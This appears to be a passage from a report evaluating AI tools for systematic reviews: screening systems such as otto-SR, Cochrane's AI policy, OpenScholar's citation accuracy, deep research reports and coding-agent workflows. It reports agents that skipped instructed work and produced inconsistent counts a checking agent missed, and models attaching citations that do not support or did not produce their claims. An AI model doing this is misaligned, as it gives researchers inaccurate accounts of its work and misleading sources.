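Sollini and colleagues also tested a customised version of ChatGPT on assessing risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a study's design distorted its result. Its ratings matched the human ratings 55.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.286.

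For the last task, the chatbots had to write the paper from the human team's tables and figures. Five reviewers compared the drafts with the published version. The title was the only section that any chatbot got fully right. DeepSeek's main text had 487 words, compared with 4,252 in the published review, and only Claude included a reference list. The test used simple prompts in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled user could get from a current model.

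### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues presented in June 2025. It used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares the system with graduate-level researchers at screening 32,357 records from five reviews and extracting 4,495 data points from seven reviews.

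| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Specificity in screening | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of extraction | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In the earlier example of 5,000 abstracts, otto-SR would miss one or two of the 50 relevant papers, and the human team would miss about nine. Each would keep about 100 irrelevant papers.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how accurately people are assumed to screen. Elicit's own comparison uses figures of 98% recall and 69% specificity for two human reviewers screening abstracts. Those reviewers would miss one relevant paper out of 50 but keep more than 1,500 irrelevant ones. These figures differ from those in the otto-SR test partly because people are usually lenient with abstracts, knowing they can reject a paper later, whereas the otto-SR test used the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening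 as its standard. A claim that a system beats people therefore means little unless readers know which people it was compared with and at which stage.

The team then used otto-SR to redo and update a full issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, says this took two days and estimates that people would have needed about 12 work-years. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original reviews, so they weren't necessarily oversights.

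Justin Clark of Bond University objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (quoted in a *Nature* news story excerpted in Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). It didn't design the review, run the search, judge risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected systems to add new studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought automating a complete review from scratch would take longer.

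The revised preprint partly answers this with a test of risk-of-bias judgements on 345 studies, in which agreement with the reference ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 depending on the checklist. It also clarifies that two people reviewed every discrepancy in the Cochrane rerun and verified the data behind the new pooled estimates, so the changed conclusions didn't come from software alone. The conference abstract calls the system's performance "superhuman", while the revised preprint calls it "high". According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR was still unreleased in 2026, so outsiders can't easily check either description.

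### Why a lost paper is worse than a wrong entry

Reviewers should prefer a screener with high recall, even if its specificity is mediocre, because a paper that is wrongly excluded appears in the finished review only in the total for excluded records. If the screener wrongly keeps a paper, someone will probably notice after spending a few minutes on the full text.

Rereading a sample of the rejected abstracts is a weak safeguard. Suppose the screener wrongly rejected five of the 50 relevant papers, and the reviewers reread a random 500 of the roughly 4,600 rejected abstracts. They would have a 56% chance of finding none of the five. If the screener had wrongly rejected 20, the chance of finding none would be about 10%. This check can expose a very poor screener, but it can't confirm that recall is above 90%.

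It is safer to have a person and a model, or two models, screen every record and to exclude only what both reject. In the test on 23 Cochrane reviews, 66 such combinations found every relevant paper in the balanced set. On the full search results, the highest precision among them was 14.5%, meaning that about one in seven of the records kept was relevant. Flemyng and colleagues similarly suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens the abstracts.

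A wrong entry in the data table is easier to catch than a wrongly excluded paper, because the source is still in the review. If the table gives 120 participants and the quotation beside it gives 102, a reader can correct the number in seconds. SciDaSynth links table entries to the original passages to allow such checks, and it groups similar entries so that users can spot inconsistent terms or units. Wang, Huey and colleagues, who developed SciDaSynth, report that nutrition and language-technology researchers in their user study produced good data much faster with the tool than with the other methods they used.

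Quotations don't expose every error, because an accurate quotation can come from the wrong treatment group or follow-up visit. They also can't show what the model left out, which was by far the most common fault in the nursing trials. To find omissions, someone has to open the paper, at least for the numbers that go into the pooled estimate.

### What Cochrane and its partners allow

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, issued a joint position on AI. The position, set out by Flemyng and colleagues, allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the software.

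The position builds on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis). Reviewers should decide on the use of AI when they write the protocol, and test the tool on their own material if existing evaluations don't fit. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or what its result was, but they generally don't need to report a spelling or grammar checker. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why its use was justified, and disclose any financial interest in it. The organisations also ask developers to publish evaluations of their tools.

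Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, most often for screening. The respondents' biggest obstacle was not knowing how well the tools worked.

Cochrane has designed a study called CESAR to compare AI tools with conventional methods across roughly 15 updates of its own reviews. All the tools share one comparison group, and the researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without starting over, which suits software that may change several times during a study. In 2026, Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions. The selection panel had removed two other candidates because they had no public evaluations. Selection is not an endorsement, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*.

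Independent testing matters because many evaluations come from the tools' own developers. Retraction Watch reports that a Cochrane journal invited the team behind Nested Knowledge to describe the system, published the article in October 2025 and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest. The team had disclosed its shares in the company.

In March 2026, Cochrane issued further guidance on using AI at each stage of a review. But in a comment in *Nature* that year, *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, its new editor-in-chief called current tools "far from ready for mainstream adoption" and wrote that, for each review, the whole process had so far taken longer than manual work. Elicit, however, advertises a time saving of 80%. Cochrane's experience includes long periods of training for the software and its users, which a count of the hours spent screening and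 extracting would miss.

The editor would prefer developers to build shared databases of studies that people have checked. At present, a team reviewing malaria treatments for children and a team reviewing them for adults each screen the trials and extract their data. With a shared database, they would need to do that work only once.

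## Writing a synthesis from retrieved papers, and whether its citations hold

After searching, screening and extracting, a reviewer has to combine many results into one account, and nearly every sentence of it needs a source. AI assistants write such accounts by retrieval-augmented generation. Because the model can copy its references from the retrieved papers, it rarely invents one, but it can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in the paper. This error is harder to catch than an invented reference, because finding it requires reading the paper rather than doing a quick search.

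### How OpenScholar writes an answer

Ai2 and the University of Washington developed OpenScholar and released its code, models and index, so outsiders can see how it works. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version in February 2026. The system answers a question in seven steps:

1. The developers have already split 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words, attached the paper's title to each block and computed an embedding for it. This gives about 234 million passages.
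2. The system gathers candidates from three places. It takes the 100 closest passages from its own index. It searches Semantic Scholar with keywords that the language model writes, and takes the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each. It also takes the top ten results of a web search limited to academic sites.
3. A reranker scores every candidate against the question. The system gives extra weight to highly cited papers, allows at most three passages from any one paper and passes the best ten to the language model.
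4. The model writes a first draft with citations.
5. The model writes up to three comments on its own draft. One comment, for example, points out that the draft covers only one type of task and asks for results on others. If something is missing, the model also writes a new query, and the system searches again.
6. The model revises the draft once for each comment.
7. The model looks for claims that need a source but have none, and adds citations to passages that support them.

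Ten passages of 250 words come to about 2,500 words, which is shorter than most research articles. The first draft is therefore based on short extracts from between four and ten papers. Adding more passages doesn't always improve the answers. When Asai and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, its answers improved as the number of passages rose from five to ten, then got worse. A version they had trained for this work performed well with up to 20.

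One of the two main versions of OpenScholar uses that trained model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other uses the same search and revision steps but writes with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

### How it compared with other systems

Asai and colleagues also built a test, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Of its 208 long-form answers, only 108 seem to be complete answers with citations. The other 100 are apparently checklists of points that a good answer should contain. The remaining 2,759 questions have neither a reference answer nor a checklist, so the team could score only a response's citations.

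On the 100 questions with checklists, all in computer science, a language model marked each response out of 100. The checklist counted for 60% of the mark, and general qualities such as length and use of citations counted for the rest. OpenScholar's small version scored 51.1 and GPT-4o without retrieval scored 45.0. The *Nature* abstract, reproduced by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, gives this lead as 6.1%. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 57.7. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the marking has a weakness, because the checklists often asked for background that the question didn't strictly need, and language models produce background easily.

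The nearest rival was PaperQA2, another literature agent from 2024, which scored 45.6. It used GPT-4o to rerank passages, summarise them and write the answer. The comparison may be unfair to PaperQA2, because Asai and colleagues could give it only open-access papers. PaperQA2 cost between $0.30 and $2.30 per question, while OpenScholar's small version cost about a third of a cent.

GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78% to 90% of its references, according to the *Nature* abstract. The rate for biomedicine was slightly higher in the preprint's detailed results, at 94.8%. OpenScholar's small version invented none in the same test.

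### What the experts preferred

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 108 complete answers used for the comparison with people. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and they spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. Sixteen experts then compared the human answers with those from three systems. Twelve of these experts had also written answers, but nobody judged a response to their own question.

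| System | Judges preferred the AI answer | Tie | Judges preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, 8 billion parameters | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The main reason was coverage. The judges rated both versions of OpenScholar above the human writers for range and depth. But they rated the small version below the human writers on organisation and relevance.

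Longer answers can cover more easily, but length can't be the whole reason the judges preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words depending on the version, while the human answers averaged 424. To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues took 50 answers from OpenScholar's GPT-4o version and had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words each. The judges preferred the shortened answer or declared a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

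The judges spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, which is enough to read two answers but not to open the papers they cite. Asai and colleagues say the judges may have paid more attention to writing quality than to whether the facts and citations were correct. Of the 59 written explanations they analysed from the judges, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. Some judges also noted that OpenScholar had cited outdated papers or overlooked more representative ones.

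An answer written in under an hour is also a weak standard for a literature review. In that time a specialist can find and skim a handful of papers and write a few paragraphs. The experiment is good evidence that OpenScholar can do that job, and that many specialists would prefer its answer. Writing a review article takes weeks or months of reading papers in full, comparing their methods and working out why their results disagree, which nobody in this experiment did. According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the developers emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

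According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar led to ScholarQA and then to the report-writing feature in Asta. A newer system, DR Tulu, searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures describe how well the citations in a text hold up. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

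- Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that make a claim about the world
- Citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

The names come from the measures for searches, but these two apply to a finished text and take no account of papers that the search missed. Suppose an assistant writes this invented paragraph about nurses, citing five real papers, A to E:

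| Sentence | Cited papers | What the papers report | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who worked nights had higher blood pressure than those who worked days. | A | A found this. | Yes |
| The difference was larger in nurses over 50. | A, B | B found this. A did not analyse age. | Yes |
| It appeared in both hospitals and care homes. | C, D | C studied only hospitals and D only care homes. Each found the difference. | Yes, by C and D together |
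| Blood pressure returns to normal after a move to day shifts. | E | E measured night workers once and did not follow them. | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 75%. The paragraph contains six citations, counting A twice. Four of them count as supporting: A in the first sentence, B in the second, and C and D in the third. C and D each support only half of their sentence, but Liu and colleagues count such citations if together they support the whole sentence and neither does alone. Citation precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

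An assistant could raise its recall by citing every paper it has found after every sentence, but its precision would collapse. It could raise its precision by citing only when the match is obvious, but many sentences would then have no source. Testers therefore often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the paragraph above, this is 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 ÷ (0.67 + 0.75), or about 71%.

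None of these scores measures how much an error matters. The unsupported fourth sentence is the only one a hospital might act on, but recall would have been the same if the first sentence had been unsupported instead.

On the 108 questions that the judges saw, OpenScholar's small version had a citation F1 of 42.8% and the GPT-4o version had 37.5%. The judges much preferred the GPT-4o version despite its weaker citations, which fits the suspicion that they seldom checked the citations. The scores probably understate both versions' citation quality, because Asai and colleagues scored each sentence separately, and the citation in a neighbouring sentence often supported a sentence that had none. The *Nature* abstract describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on a par with human experts', which implies that the experts' answers also fell far short of 100% on this measure.

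Asai and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing reranking cut the small version's F1 on the computer science questions from 47.9% to 28.2%, while removing the final citation check cut it only to 44.0%. Choosing the right ten passages therefore improved the model's citations much more than checking the finished text did.

### From early AI search engines to GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues devised their measures for the first search engines that answered in prose. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Liu and colleagues set a strict standard,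 expecting a source even for obvious statements such as "The Pope is Catholic".

They also found that answers people rated as more useful tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. They suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text usually matches its source, but it often doesn't quite answer the question. When an engine combines and rewords its sources, the answer reads better, but each rewording can introduce an error. These engines are long out of date, but the more popular of OpenScholar's two versions also cited less accurately.

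*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

Their program, SourceCheckup, had appeared a year earlier in a preprint by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* The program splits each answer into single statements, so a sentence about how often an inherited iron disorder causes illness in men and in women becomes one statement for each sex. It then downloads every source in the answer, and a language model checks each statement against each source. For the preprint, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statement and source. The program agreed with their majority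 verdict 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

The program counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even if the answer cites that source for something else, so readers who checked only the citation beside each statement would probably find more than 30% unsupported. An unsupported statement can still be true, for example if the model reproduced a correct fact from its training and cited a page that doesn't mention it.

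Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in certain answers. A sample in the preprint averaged between four and five statements per answer. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about a fifth of such answers would be fully supported, but about half were. Finding one bad citation is therefore a good reason to check the others in the same answer.

The preprint had reported almost the same rates for the older GPT-4 with Bing search in January 2024, so the newer model was not obviously better. Both versions of the study used questions typical of patients and doctors, and the older GPT-4 cited mostly health websites, so the rate for a literature review based on research papers could be higher or lower.

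### Deep research reports

A deep research tool reads far more sources than OpenScholar and writes a much longer report, which gives it more opportunities to attach the wrong source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports on general research questions. All the models used the same kind of search agent, so the results apply to the models, not the commercial products built on them. A program collected the citations and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each linked page was on topic and whether it confirmed the specific claim.

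| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page confirms the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checks citations by clicking a few links will rarely find a problem. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the claims passed the fact check. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 worse than GPT-5.2.

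Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between limits of 2 and 10 calls. Link quality and topical relevance stayed good throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. A longer search could also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to confirm, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

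The low scores partly reflect how the test worked. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were wrong. The program also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. If a model wrote two sentences of its own commentary and then a cited fact, all three had to match the source.

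Other tests give quite different figures. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, also checks whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results on this test ranging from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search. The paper also reports that the best system on DRACO, a test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Because the tests used different models, questions and scoring rules, their results don't show whether deep research tools are improving. In all of them, though, a noticeable share of citations failed even in good systems.

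### Where the mistakes enter

A deep research system usually consists of several agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. The study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks and checked about 200 sentences from most of the agents against the material each agent had received.

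The agents that handled one document at a time had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. Most of the agents that combined several sources had far higher rates. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher agent made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages but in 62.0% of the sentences summarising all the results of a search. The researcher agent that used these summaries made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences.

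In a system called MS-Agent, the searcher that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while the agent that wrote the chapters made mistakes in 61.6%. Combining sources was evidently the harder task, because the chapter writer did worse despite running on a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) than the searcher (GPT-5 nano, a very small model).

Many of these mistakes were in the citation rather than the fact. An agent might use a note that had no citation, drop a note's citation, or merge findings from two papers and cite only one. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of those were claims that its material didn't fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

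Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to the system. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, and the reports were no worse in other ways. The gains are modest, and the measurements are rough because the automatic judge agreed with people on only 76% of the 50 sentences they both assessed.

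Researchers are better off having an assistant summarise papers one at a time and combining the summaries by hand. This takes longer, but it avoids the step in which these systems made most of their mistakes. It also lets the researcher check each summary against the original paper.

### Citing a paper without using it

A model may recall a fact from its training and then cite a paper that looks suitable, although readers tend to assume it found the fact in that paper. Researchers therefore distinguish a correct citation, in which the paper supports the claim, from a faithful one, in which the model used the paper to write the claim. Citation precision and recall measure only correctness.

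van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see what makes it cite. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice. In one run, the prompt included a document with the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). In the other, it included an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

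They then copied the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how its tendency to cite changed:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) ÷ (relevant run − irrelevant run)

Each term measures how strongly the model favors starting a citation over ending the sentence. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they made no difference.

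The model's citations depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Early in its processing, the model seemed to mark "Uganda" in the question as a word that had already appeared in the document. Changing the internal values at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation, even with the question's wording unchanged. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive, though they should have mattered most if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

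van Dort and Heuss could also adjust citing with little effect on the answer. When they strengthened the parts of the model that promote citation by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed. When they weakened the parts on which citing depends, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared, with a small loss of accuracy. A model can therefore produce the answer by one process and attach the citation by another.

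The experiment doesn't prove that the two processes are always separate. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so the processes could share some parts. They studied one small model, mostly on questions with a one-word answer and a single document, so a larger model writing about ten papers could work differently.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a similar weakness by editing the passages given to a model. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a question and five passages and had it answer with citations. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited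 the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9.1% and 14.8% of citations moved to the altered passage in this way. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, 2.9% did. The added words caused the change, because without them the model would not have cited those passages for the same claims. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as unreliably as the original model and the third was slightly worse, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the right passage.

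Papers on one subject share most of their vocabulary even when nobody has planted words in them. Reports of ten trials of the same drug will all contain its name, the disease and the main outcome. If a model matches citations partly by shared words, it could easily attach one trial's result to another trial. Such an error is hard to spot because the cited paper looks right until someone checks the number. The last step in OpenScholar carries some of this risk too, because it adds citations to sentences the model has already written. Those citations can be correct, but the model didn't need the cited passages to write the sentences.

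### Retracted papers

A citation can be correct and faithful and still mislead, because the cited paper may be unsound. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Citation precision and recall measure only whether the source supports the claim. If an assistant wrote that a drug halved deaths and cited a trial that reported this, the sentence would count as fully supported even if the journal had retracted the trial because its data were fabricated.

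OpenScholar's design makes such a mistake possible. Each passage in its index contains a paper's title and 250 words of its text, which may not show that the paper was retracted. The index described in the preprint includes papers up to October 2024 and can't reflect later retractions until someone rebuilds it. The ranking also favours highly cited papers, and a retracted paper keeps its existing citations. An assistant that searches the live web is more likely to find the retraction notice, but only if it looks for one.

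A high citation score on the usual tests isn't evidence that an AI system avoids retracted papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes two of the main tests. DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of a report separately from the accuracy of its citations. ReportBench uses published surveys as its standard, compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web. The survey found no test that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

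Reviewers can check for retractions much faster than they can check whether a paper supports a claim. PubMed labels retracted articles, most publishers mark them on the article's page, and a program can compare a list of DOIs with a database of retractions in seconds. The check is worth repeating just before publication, since a journal may retract a paper while the review is in progress.

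## Coding agents tested on one published review

Researchers who could code had short programs for handling lists of references long before chatbots. *A guide to performing systematic literature reviews in bioinformatics* (2017) includes a Python program that reads a file with one reference per line, finds each DOI and writes a new list without duplicates. It also shows the lines it can't sort reliably so that a person can check them. *Straightforward Bibliography Management in R with the RefManageR Package* (2014) describes an add-on for the statistics language R that searches PubMed and stores the results as formatted references.

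Chatbots that could write code let researchers who couldn't program use such scripts. The user described the task, copied the chatbot's code, ran it and pasted any error message back into the chat. In 2025, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex removed the need for copying and pasting by running the code themselves. By May 2026, *SciAtlas* was using Claude Code as a baseline for its own search system. The paper describes an agent that writes scholarly queries, runs them through outside search tools and returns a list of papers.

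### One workflow, step by step

*PARIS* presents an open-source set of instructions and programs that take Claude Code through a whole review:

1. The researcher states the goal in one sentence. An agent splits it into five to ten concepts, with synonyms to search for and terms to exclude.
2. A second agent queries up to six sources, including OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. It saves every query word for word, with the number of results.
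3. The same agent looks for duplicates by comparing arXiv numbers, then DOIs, then the first 100 characters of the titles. The arXiv number comes first because one preprint can have different DOIs in different databases.
4. A program tries five places in turn for a PDF of each paper, without bypassing paywalls.
5. Another agent scores each record from 0 to 10 for relevance, gives a reason and normally keeps those that score at least 4. The researcher decides on borderline papers.
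6. Further agents build a data table, analyse the collection and list its gaps. The researcher chooses whether to search again.
7. An agent proposes an outline. Once the researcher approves it, the agent writes a draft that may cite only papers in the table, and another agent checks the draft.

Each agent saves its work in a file, and the next agent starts from that file. The researcher ends up with a folder containing the queries, the PDFs and the reason for each exclusion. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a similar system. The system builds a Boolean query that the researcher can edit, and it saves the query with the settings, result counts and errors, so others can run the search again.

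The developers of PARIS tried it on two subjects in October 2026 and then audited the folders. In the run on AI methods for systematic reviews, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search agent was instructed to fetch every page of results but captured only the first five or six records from most OpenAlex queries. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases instead of abstracts, and the next agent used those to screen the papers. Four files gave different totals for the included papers (114, 117, 123 and 125), and the agent that checked the draft didn't catch the discrepancy.

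The other run, on chatbots and students' learning, used Claude Opus 5.5, and its counts were more consistent. It included 100 studies but had the full text of only 56. When the workflow paused for a decision on 72 borderline papers, the researcher left all of them to the agent, so the pause added no human judgment.

The saved files made these faults easy to trace but did not prevent them. The developers advise users to check the query log for missing results and to recompute every number from the data. They have not yet compared PARIS's reviews with human ones.

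### Turning papers into a database

*Material Database Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026) used Codex and Claude Code to extract data from materials science papers, where many results appear only in graphs. The user gives the main agent a folder of PDFs. A conversion program turns each PDF into text and images in a separate subfolder. Several helper agents then work through the subfolders in parallel and write the data from each paper into a structured file. A final agent merges these files into one table.

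The team used this system to rebuild two databases compiled by hand. The first has 789 rows on metal 3D printing, and the five models tested produced between 606 and 828. The second has 366 rows on alloys, and the models produced between 418 and 629. Chandrasekhar and colleagues think the extra alloy rows are points that the models read off curves in the graphs.

The team then compared 100 matching rows from each database. For the energy used per millimetre, which papers usually state in the text, every model had an F1 score of at least 97%. For the depth of the melted metal, which often appears only in figures, scores ranged from 36% to 75%. For the alloys' yield strength (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently), Claude Opus 4.6 was off by an average of 0.3 megapascals and GPT-5.4 by 138. The alloy figures somewhat overstate the system's accuracy, because the team paired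 rows only if their hardness values already agreed, which excluded any row with the wrong hardness.

AI models have only recently become able to read graphs accurately. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had six models read five temperatures from one published curve. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was off by an average of 186 kelvin. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was off by an average of 6.4 kelvin, and the four models released from December 2025 onwards were off by between 1.1 and 3.4 kelvin. One curve is a small test, but the error fell so much that a reviewer who gave up on extracting graph data with a model in 2024 had reason to try again a year later.

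Some teams now leave most of the reading to models. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, Claude Opus 5.5 read every report that passed a first filter, judged its eligibility and filled in the data table. It also gave each row a confidence level so that people could review the low-confidence ones. This catches errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

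### The Spanish plume review

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents and four other tools against a published human review. The review covers the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. EUMeTrain's *Meteorological Physical Background* defines it as warm air lifted from the Spanish plateau ahead of a low-pressure trough moving east over the Bay of Biscay.

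David Schultz, a meteorologist at the University of Manchester, had published the review with two co-authors in 2025. They had searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102 articles from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, and the other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

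In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find the articles that contain the phrase, without using the review. The prompt named the same databases and required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article. The team then repeated the search with Codex and Claude Code after signing in to the university library. A coding agent can use a library login because it works through a browser on the user's computer.

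| Tool | Model | Found without controlled access, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |
| All five together | | 57 | |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true figure and the total of 57 may both be higher. Every article that the other four tools reported was on the human list, so they made no false finds but also found nothing that the human search had missed.

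Codex reached 41% before the login, close to the 39.5% that Elicit averaged on four health reviews. Codex reached 80% with the login, still short of the 90% that Lau and Golder consider the minimum for a systematic review.

### What kept the tools out

Paywalls accounted for many of the missed articles. Neither coding agent could use Web of Science without a subscription. Wiley's journals published 62 of the 102 articles. Codex found 21 of these without the login and 53 with it, while Claude Code found 12 without it and 53 with it.

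Some websites also blocked the agents from material that anyone can read. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there. Codex could access the site and found eight. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and stopped Claude Code after 15 results.

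Wiley offers articles in the magazine *Weather* from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a program can open the pages but can't search them for a phrase. The five tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with seven of 11 in other journals. An index can also miss a phrase if it doesn't search full text. Web of Science, which doesn't, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which does, returned 183.

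The login let the agents past some of the bot blocks as well as the paywalls, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran each search only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 15 articles to 79.

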